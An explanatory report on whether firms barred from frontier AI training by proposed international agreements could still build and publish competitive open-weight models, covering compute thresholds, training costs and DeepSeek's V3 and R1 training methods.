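# Open-weight AI models from firms barred from frontier training

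## What exclusion from frontier training would mean

Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the trained numbers that determine how it behaves. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. Since 2023 a number of researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements that would bar ordinary companies from training the most powerful models, open or closed. In the stricter proposals, a single international body, called a joint project, would have the sole right to train such models or the sole power to license others to do so. Every other developer would have to keep its training below a set amount of computing, called the licensing threshold. Could the excluded firms still make models that people want to use, and publish the weights? And would governments that had already restricted training allow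 them to publish?

No existing regime bars firms from frontier training. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and noted that many existing efforts relied on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched a joint project led by the United States and its allies that would absorb the remaining frontier projects at a late stage, and thought that building such institutions might take years or decades. Because no firm has operated under such a ban, the evidence comes from cases that resemble it in some respect: companies that trained strong models on restricted supplies of chips, a large company that gave its models away and then stopped, and existing laws that attach duties to large training runs.

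### From training run to published weights

A language model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually largest training run, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the same errors a little less likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

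Post-training covers all later changes to the parameters. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a human judge scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, but every answer still takes computation, called inference compute to distinguish it from the training compute used to make the model.

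A treaty would have to settle which of these stages count toward the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers would count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and even use. If only pre-training counts, an excluded firm can take a base model that is within the limit and use as much computing as it likes for reinforcement learning. If everything counts, a firm that builds on another developer's published model would presumably have to add that developer's computing to its own. Otherwise, a chain of firms could train one large model with each firm staying under the limit.

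Publishing a model's weights means putting its trained parameters online. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge, train it further on private data, compress it to fit smaller machines, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A license may forbid some of this, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing it. Many developers publish the weights but not the training data or code, so their models are not fully open source and outsiders cannot rebuild them from scratch.

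Releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A company with a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, it can only release a better version and hope that people switch. If the parties to a licensing regime later lowered the threshold, models published under the old limit would therefore remain in circulation.

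### How large a run is, and what it costs

The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A standard estimate of the training compute of a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes roughly four more. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. Many current models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the active parameters are a small share of the total.

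Training a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 10 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 450 billion inactive parameters take up memory but add almost nothing to this total. A regime with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would bar an excluded firm from this run, while one with a threshold of 10^25 would allow it.

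Running the invented model requires only the first two of the six operations, so each token it reads or writes takes about 10^11 FLOP. After 30 trillion tokens, running the model would have used as much computing as training it. A popular model can reach that point, and a limit on training alone doesn't restrict the computing used to run it.

Drafters like to set limits in FLOP because more training compute tends to bring more ability and large concentrations of chips are hard to hide. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at different levels, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The two that included a numerical threshold for a joint laboratory set it at 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP.

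These figures are easier to interpret when converted into money. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job, somewhat under half its theoretical peak. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP takes 2.5 billion chip-seconds, or about 694,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish in 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a common round figure, the run would cost about $1.4 million.

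The round figure is now too low. The price of a one-year H100 contract fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At the end of November 2026, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour, which raises the cost of 10^24 FLOP to about $2.05 million.

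| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Rental cost at $2.95 an hour | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 694 | $2,050 | Lowest limit in the review by Scholefield and colleagues |
| 10^23 | 69,400 | $205,000 | Lower of the two joint-laboratory thresholds |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $2.05 million | Higher of the two joint-laboratory thresholds |
| 10^25 | 6.94 million | $20.5 million | Highest starting point for regulation in the review |
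| 10^26 | 69.4 million | $205 million | Largest runs as of September 2024, according to Belfield |
| 10^27 | 694 million | $2.05 billion | Ten times those runs |

The costs in the table are accurate to within about a factor of two. Even for a single type of chip, the price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 the median advertised rate was $3.53 an hour, compared with $2.74 in actual transactions. Prices also change over time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists the H100 at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, when 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $4.6 million. A treaty that fixes a number of operations therefore does not fix the cost of reaching it. Firms also can't always buy at the going rate. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity was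 sold out for every type of chip in early 2026, and no firm could rent 694 million chip-hours on short notice in any market.

The rental bill for the final run is also only part of what a developer pays. Before that run, the developer has to pay for many smaller ones that test designs and data mixtures, some of which fail, and for the researchers who carry them out. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic, one of the leading developers of closed models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. That would rent enough H100 time for almost five runs of 10^27 FLOP. The total does not separate experiments from other uses of computing, so it cannot serve as a multiplier for the table, but it suggests that a firm with exactly $2 billion could not produce a leading model at 10^27 FLOP.

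A ban on training above a compute threshold would affect only developers that could otherwise afford such training, so a lower threshold would affect more of them. Belfield expected frontier runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars, more than any academic group, open-source group or start-up could afford, so that regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP would therefore take little from anyone except those companies, but one of 10^23 FLOP would also reach university departments and small start-ups, which can afford a $205,000 training run.

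Belfield's argument rests on the assumption that progress will keep requiring ever more computing power. Belfield conceded that the case for such institutions would be much weaker if better algorithms delivered the same ability from smaller training runs, or if firms learned to spread a run across many scattered sites. Either development would also help excluded firms.

Some regimes would restrict access to chips as well as training runs. Belfield proposed that countries without an approved system of regulation should be barred from importing advanced chips. A firm in such a country would have trouble serving its models to customers as well as training them, whereas a firm under a limit on training alone could still buy as many chips as it liked and use them for anything other than the restricted training.

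### Three meanings of "competitive"

People who ask whether excluded firms could stay competitive may have any of three standards in mind, and the answers can differ.

The most demanding standard is equality with the best model the joint project has, released or not. This is the one that matters to anyone worried about who holds the most powerful technology, but it is also the hardest to check from outside, since the project might withhold a model for months of testing, or permanently.

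A lower standard is matching what the project sells to the public. Whether an excluded firm could meet it depends heavily on the project's release policy. If the project released only weakened or older models for safety reasons, the firm could match those while remaining far behind the project's internal models. The two standards would be the same if the project released its best models immediately.

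The least demanding condition is that enough customers choose the excluded firm's model for its price, its privacy or the control it gives them. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to an outside service. A manufacturer may want to train a model on its own designs, or to ensure that no supplier can change or retire the model it depends on. If the firm's model does their work acceptably, such customers may choose it even when a better one exists elsewhere.

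Developers of open-weight models already show that a firm can miss the highest standard and still meet the lowest. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells price data on computing, compared eleven open-weight and eight closed models on a common index of ability in September 2026. The best closed models scored above every open one tested. But for a given level of ability, the cheapest qualifying open-weight model completed a task for roughly a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. At some levels, a closed model was cheaper. A buyer who needed only a middling score would still often have picked an open model.

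Part of the saving comes from being free to choose the hardware. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with 5.1 billion active parameters, on rented chips. On Nvidia's A100, a chip announced in 2020, a million tokens of output cost 12 cents with the chip fully busy and 29 cents under a more realistic load. Both figures were lower than those for the newer H100, although they cover only computing and the measurements for the two chips came from different setups. An excluded firm's customers might therefore not need scarce new chips.

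Prices across the market are consistent with this. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices had plunged because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the corporate-spending company Ramp, told Phillips, "You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done." The businesses that used AI most were slowing their spending fastest.

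It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a world with a joint project. The price war requires two sellers at the frontier, and a project with a monopoly would be the only one. It might charge high prices, which would let excluded firms sell weaker models at a profit, or governments might subsidize its services and drive those firms out of the market. Customers' needs could also change, since a model that is good enough for this year's office work may not be good enough once their competitors use a much stronger one.

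A developer may also fail to survive even if customers choose its model. Anyone may host published weights, so the developer competes with every other host of its own model. Ornn cites listings from September 2026 in which 18 to 22 providers offered the same widely used open models, with the most expensive charging 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. The services were not identical, but buyers had alternatives, and the developer earns nothing when they use another host unless the license says otherwise. A final training run at 10^24 FLOP costs a couple of million dollars, which a sponsor or a profitable cloud business could write off. At 10^26 FLOP it costs a couple of hundred million, which is much harder to justify if the firm gives the model away.

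## Three draft regimes and what each leaves to outsiders

The wording of the agreement would determine how large a model an excluded firm could train. The limits in published drafts differ by a factor of a thousand, which is the difference between a training run that costs about $2 million and one that costs about $2 billion. The drafts also differ on whether anyone could go above the limit, what firms could do with existing models, and whether they could keep looking for better training methods.

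### A monopoly above 10^24 FLOP

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the purest form of a joint project. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) MAGIC would be a highly secure facility and the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would forbid every other training run above a set size. The suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP, given the frontier models of 2023.

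That limit was already well below the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The limit would have allowed an excluded firm about a twentieth of that.

MAGIC would start with models at about GPT-4's level and make them more capable only after proving them safe. Without that proof, it would wait. An outsider might then catch up without a larger training run, because better methods would produce more capable models from the same 10^24 FLOP. Hausenloy and colleagues expected methods to improve in this way and proposed lowering the compute limit over time.

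Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which would have to block any customer's training run above the limit. A firm that owned its chips could avoid this check, so the members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that did not join.

The MAGIC plan would restrict outsiders' access to researchers and discoveries, as well as barring them from large training runs. MAGIC would try to hire the best researchers, under contracts that forbid them to work on similar projects after they leave. It would also vet its discoveries before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues worried in particular about methods that get the same ability from a smaller model, because other developers could use them to make the largest models much stronger. Excluded firms would want these same methods. They could still build narrow systems,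 such as fraud detectors and medical imaging tools. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would also lend out computing power remotely and monitor its use.

The proposal contains no specific rule on publishing weights. It does call for "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else", which could mean a ban on sharing models or just the ban on training them.

Hausenloy and colleagues would have national authorities monitor and audit a middle tier of training runs, between those that anyone could make and those that only MAGIC could make. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a companion paper written for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, sets a much harder condition. It keeps the ban at 10^24 FLOP and adds a lower "danger threshold", but gives no number for it. A firm that wanted to train a model between the two would have to convince a regulator that the risk of human extinction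 was acceptably low. MAGIC would impose no rules below the danger threshold.

It isn't clear that any firm could meet this condition. Miotti's examples of suitable evidence include proof that the developer can stop the model from ever producing certain content, and proof that breaking its safeguards would cost more than a set amount, such as $100,000. Miotti concedes that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. Until they do, the middle tier would amount to a ban, and the effective limit on excluded firms would be the danger threshold, wherever MAGIC set it.

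Developers of open-weight models would have the most trouble. Retraining a small published model to drop its refusals may cost far less than $100,000. Miotti also wants governments to have a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use in an emergency, but nobody can withdraw published weights. A regulator who took these requirements seriously might license closed models in the middle tier and refuse open ones, although the paper draws no such distinction.

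### Permission above 10^27 FLOP

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a much looser arrangement. It is modeled on Intelsat, the consortium that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites, with the members as investors. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the note in January 2026 as work in progress, and its author expected to be wrong about many of the specifics.

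"Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries essential to the chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). It would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

A draft treaty at the end of the note sets the licensing threshold at 10^27 FLOP. Above it, developers in member countries would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to check that they were not giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. Below it, the text sets no limit on training and no rule on publishing weights, though members also promise to abide by the organization's other agreements, which could add one.

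The note is inconsistent about runs above the 10^27 FLOP threshold. Under its summary, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project, but the treaty text would let outsiders conduct them with permission. The summary doesn't define "frontier". If the word means anything above the threshold, the inconsistency doesn't matter to a firm that never planned to exceed it. If it means anything close to the best existing models, the ban would also cover smaller runs that the treaty text permits. The treaty text is more exact and probably the better guide to what Forethought intended.

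Even with a legal route to approval, few general-purpose models might qualify. A model that writes and debugs software well is already useful to AI researchers, so the project would have to decide how much of this ability to allow. If the firm planned to publish the weights, the project would have to consider whether users could train the missing skills back in. A model for weather forecasting or protein design would be easier to approve.

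Firms could also join the project instead of competing with it. Some would win contracts to develop its frontier models, and Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. Others could buy part of the 23% of equity that the plan sets aside for later investors. Shares held by companies would bring profits but no votes, and shareholders would need the same approval as anyone else for a large training run.

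An excluded firm's prospects would depend heavily on its country. The treaty text lists the ability to buy frontier chips (H100s or better) as a benefit of membership. Non-member countries would count as "in good standing" if they had made no unapproved training run above 10^27 FLOP and had not attacked a member. Their listed benefits include a share of the profits and paid access to some of the project's models, but not frontier chips. Members would exclude all remaining countries from AI-related trade. A firm in a non-member country might therefore run out of chips long before it reached 10^27 FLOP.

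The project could help excluded firms a great deal by publishing its own weights, since they could build on a frontier model without paying to train one. The treaty text makes publishing the weights a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes. The main proposal also requires the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them, so no release could pass without American consent. If countries held all the shares, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to approve a release.

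The treaty's aims also weigh against publication. The preamble promises "secure" AGI, which it defines as models that nobody can steal or realistically alter into unsafe ones. A released model would be consistent with that promise only if it were too weak to do serious harm even after hostile retraining, and such a model would probably help a firm trying to catch up only a little.

### A halt with no project

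The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Its November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would leave every developer in the position of an excluded firm. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability, potentially for decades. They think nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align such systems with human values, so a joint project would not remove the danger. They mention a globally monitored project only as one possible condition for lifting the restrictions later.

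Developers could do training runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code, open their data to supervised inspection and obtain written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. They could use only techniques on an approved list. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, although the coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Switching to faster, less precise arithmetic would not lower a developer's FLOP count.

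Controls on hardware would make these limits harder to evade. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and that, under optimistic assumptions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small firm could fine-tune models in its own office, but secretly training a large one there would be impractical.

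The draft has a separate limit for models that already exist. It would count all further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and it would ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody could stop people from using the ones with public weights, and they aim only to prevent large modifications. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below existing levels.

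A post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP is fairly generous for adapting a model but small for rebuilding one. Training a published model with 50 billion active parameters takes 6 × (5 × 10^10), or 3 × 10^11, FLOP per token. The allowance would cover about 330 billion tokens, and the 10^22 FLOP that need no approval would cover about 33 billion. A firm could teach the model a specialist field or a company's documents with far fewer. But 330 billion tokens is only about 3% of a 10-trillion-token pre-training run. Reinforcement learning, which the draft also counts as training, could use up the allowance faster if the authorities included the computing used for the model's practice attempts.

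Firms may be able to get around this limit by post-training the same model in turn. The limit applies to a post-training run, and the articles do not specify whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. However, the inspectors would have to approve each large run and could refuse the later ones.

The MIRI draft's research restrictions might hurt excluded firms more than any of the numerical limits. Under MAGIC or Intelsat for AGI, a firm that had reached its limit could still improve its models by finding better methods. The MIRI draft restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose models or dramatically cut the computing needed to develop them. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on methods for spreading training across sites outside the monitored facilities. Officials would class each restricted topic as controlled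 or prohibited. Controlled research could continue under monitoring, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it necessary, because limiting only computing power would still let AI improve through better algorithms. They would not restrict applied work in fields such as drug discovery. Their definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes better prompting, because it doesn't change a model's parameters. Officials would still watch for prompts that made old models much stronger.

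The website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies has a broader version of the ban. It covers any improvement to frontier methods that would make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use, as well as training methods for consumer hardware and all research on AI beyond machine learning. A firm could need permission for its research even if it only wanted to make an old open-weight model cheaper to run. The versions may be closer in practice than their wording suggests, since the commentary by Scher and colleagues also counts better inference algorithms as progress that a ban would have to stop.

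A halt would protect companies that already had strong models. They could keep selling access to those models, even ones trained with hundreds of times as much compute as the new limit allowed, and no newcomer could legally train a rival of the same size. A firm without such a model would have to rely on weights others had published, plus whatever it could add with 10^23 FLOP. Anyone who wanted strong open-weight models to remain available would have a reason to publish them before the agreement took effect.

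### Which existing models the limits would have stopped

Epoch AI labels its estimates of training compute by confidence, and "Speculative" marks the least certain of the estimates below. The last two columns compare each model with the 10^24 limit in MAGIC and the MIRI draft, and with the 10^27 threshold in Intelsat for AGI.

| Model | Released | Weights | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Multiple of 10^24 | Share of 10^27 |
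|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | Open | 4.3 × 10^23 | Confident | 0.43 | 0.04% |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | Open | 8.1 × 10^23 | Confident | 0.81 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 3.3 | 0.33% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 4.9 | 0.49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 5.8 | 0.58% |
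| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Open | 3.8 × 10^25 | Confident | 38 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 66 | 6.6% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Closed | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 380 | 38% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 500 | 50% |

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped every open-weight model in the table except Gemma 2 9B and Llama 2-70B, and the MIRI draft would have required inspectors to approve even those two. A threshold of 10^27 would have stopped none of the models, open or closed. To comply with the 10^24 limit, the Chinese company Moonshot would have had to cut the training compute for Kimi K2.5 by more than four fifths. Under the 10^27 threshold, it could have made the run about 170 times larger without permission, so it would have run out of money and chips long before reaching the threshold.

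Errors in the estimates are unlikely to change the result for open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below 10^24 FLOP only if its estimate were more than three times the true figure. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model listed, would reach 10^27 FLOP only if the true figure were 26 times its estimate.

The result is much less certain for closed models. If xAI trained Grok 4 with twice as much compute as the speculative estimate, that model had already reached the 10^27 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI also lists no training compute for several prominent 2026 models, including the closed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Some recent closed models may have passed 10^27 FLOP, in which case the threshold would constrain the leading companies but leave open-weight developers plenty of room to train larger models.

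### Limits that would change

An excluded firm could not count on any of these limits staying fixed. The members of Intelsat for AGI could change the 10^27 threshold as they learned more about what models can do and as training became more efficient. Under the MIRI draft, the coalition's technical body could test legally trained models to see whether the limits were still low enough. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it.

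*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a computing limit without creating a joint project. An expert panel would review the limit regularly and could adjust it when a model reached a given level of performance with less computing than the previous best.

Under such a rule, an excluded firm's success would lead to a stricter limit. Suppose the firm trained an unusually good model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and published the weights. Regulators could test the model, conclude that the limit of 10^24 FLOP now allowed models that were too capable, and halve it. The firm could not legally repeat its run, and would have to find other uses for any chips it had bought for the next one. However, its published model might be better than anything a competitor could still legally train. How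 often regulators would need to lower the limit depends on how quickly training methods improve.

None of the three main drafts separately limits publishing the weights of a model that a firm has trained legally, though negotiators could add such a limit. They might also restrict the use of published weights through hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues include restrictions on model deployment among the controls governments could build into chips. If new chips ran only approved models, a firm could still publish the weights of an unapproved model, but its customers would need older chips to run it.

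## DeepSeek: near-frontier models on limited computing

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, publishes the weights of its main models and unusually detailed reports on how it trained them. Since late 2024, these models have scored close to the best closed models on many tests while using a fraction of the training compute. No licensing threshold has applied to DeepSeek, but its training runs fall between the limits in the draft regimes. The largest run estimated below used about ten times the 10^24 FLOP that MAGIC would allow outsiders, and about 1% of the 10^27 FLOP limit in Intelsat for AGI.

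### The V3 training run

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate gives

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, training cost $5.576 million.

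The reported figures are consistent. Doing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.664 million chip-hours requires about 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, slightly less than the 4 × 10^14 assumed earlier for a well-run H100. The run was cheap mainly because it needed few operations, not because DeepSeek got extraordinary speed out of its chips.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading closed models of the time. It did especially well in mathematics and competitive programming. It was a little behind Claude on software engineering and behind both models on factual questions in English.

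### How DeepSeek saved computing

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which collects information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward block with 256 smaller ones, called experts, plus a shared block that processes every token. A router scores how well each expert fits the current token and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.

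Each token therefore passes through only about an eighteenth of the model, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes. Training all 671 billion parameters on every token would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The real saving is less than eighteenfold, because a model that used all its parameters for every token would probably have been better.

If the router in a mixture-of-experts model keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. The usual remedy is to penalize uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affected only whether the router picked it. After every training step, the software lowered the bonus for overused experts and raised it for underused ones. Because the experts were on different machines, the chips would also have spent about as long exchanging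 data as computing. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and scheduled most of the data transfers to run during the computation.

The second method reduces the memory that attention needs. To generate a token, a model uses keys, which determine how relevant each earlier token is, and values, which hold the information to pass on. It normally stores both for every earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation they can fill a chip's memory. V3 instead stores one much shorter vector for each token, plus a small key for the token's position, and multiplies the short vector by learned matrices to reconstruct the keys and values. Each chip can then serve more users at once.

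The third method is 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's large matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can wipe out the detail in all the numbers that share its scale. DeepSeek therefore gave each small group of numbers, such as 128 in a row, its own scaling factor. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. It fixed this by moving partial sums to more precise registers at regular intervals, and left the most sensitive parts of the model in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

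Of these three methods, only mixture of experts gives a firm much more room under a FLOP threshold. Under the MIRI draft's counting rule, 8-bit arithmetic would save time and money without allowing a larger run. Compressed attention mostly saves memory when people use the model, which a training limit doesn't cover. A firm that was short of chips would still want all three.

### R1 and reinforcement learning on checkable answers

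In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a closed model that generates a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on V3.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe giving V3's base model, which had not been fine-tuned, problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The model had to write out its reasoning and then a final answer. A program rewarded it for a correct answer in the required format, and nobody graded the reasoning.

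For each problem the model made several attempts, and the software compared them with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two attempts out of ten are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +2 and each wrong one −0.5. These values determine how strongly the software reinforces or discourages each attempt. Comparing attempts this way avoids training a second large model to predict how well each attempt should score. However, if all ten attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The base model must already solve some of the problems some of the time, so this method cannot make up for a very weak one.

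V3's base model was good enough for the training to work. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown examples of this.

The resulting model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese and was poor at writing and general conversation. To make R1, Guo and colleagues added training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, fine-tuning on a broader range of tasks, and more reinforcement learning.

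| Benchmark | What it tests | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following general instructions | 24.7% | 87.6% |
| SimpleQA | Recalling facts | 30.3% | 30.1% |

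*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes R1's performance as comparable to o1's. The comparison applies best to problems with definite answers. R1 could not use a search engine or calculator, and the extra training did not improve its recall of facts.

R1 also needed much less computing than o1 probably used. A note in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including its base model, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. The second figure assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little computing for post-training.

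The reasoning stage was cheap. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1-Zero took 512 H800s about 198 hours, R1 took the same chips about 80 hours, and preparing the fine-tuning data took 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of V3's. In the supplement to the Nature version, DeepSeek gave the cost as $294,000, at $2 per chip-hour.

Even the MIRI draft might allow a project of this size. If the chips had worked as fast as they did in V3's pre-training, R1-Zero would have used about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and R1 about 5 × 10^22. The true totals are probably lower, since generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Both runs are therefore near or below the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training an existing model. A firm that already had a base model as good as V3 could perhaps have turned it into a reasoning model legally, if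 the inspectors approved the method.

### What the headline cost leaves out

The reported training costs of V3 and R1 total about $5.9 million, but a firm starting from nothing could not have produced R1 for that sum. DeepSeek says its V3 figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data.

The reports describe some of that work. DeepSeek had already developed V3's expert design and compressed attention for V2, released in May 2024. To test 8-bit arithmetic, it trained two other models on about a trillion tokens each. Before scaling up R1, it experimented on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips. V3's post-training also used reasoning examples from an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for post-training are probably too few to include training that model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*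 cites outside estimates of tens of millions to several hundred million dollars for the V3 project.

Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less computing power than the American leaders, also used much more of it for experiments than for final training runs.

Wages can also exceed the cost of the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher at DeepSeek earns roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a year, about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay after adjusting for local prices. A hundred such researchers would cost $10 million to $20 million a year, about two to four times the cost of V3's final run.

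A cluster of 2,048 H100s would cost about $64 million to buy, at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each that Scher and colleagues give. The rent of $2 an hour already covers part of this, so adding the rental and purchase figures would count the chips twice. But a firm that can't rent needs the purchase price, which is the larger sum, before it starts.

An estimate based on parameters and tokens leaves out any computing wasted on failed runs and returns to earlier checkpoints. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next generation's prediction error repeatedly jumped during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not stop the jumps from returning. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. They capped those values, and after a jump they temporarily chose experts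 using slightly older parameters.

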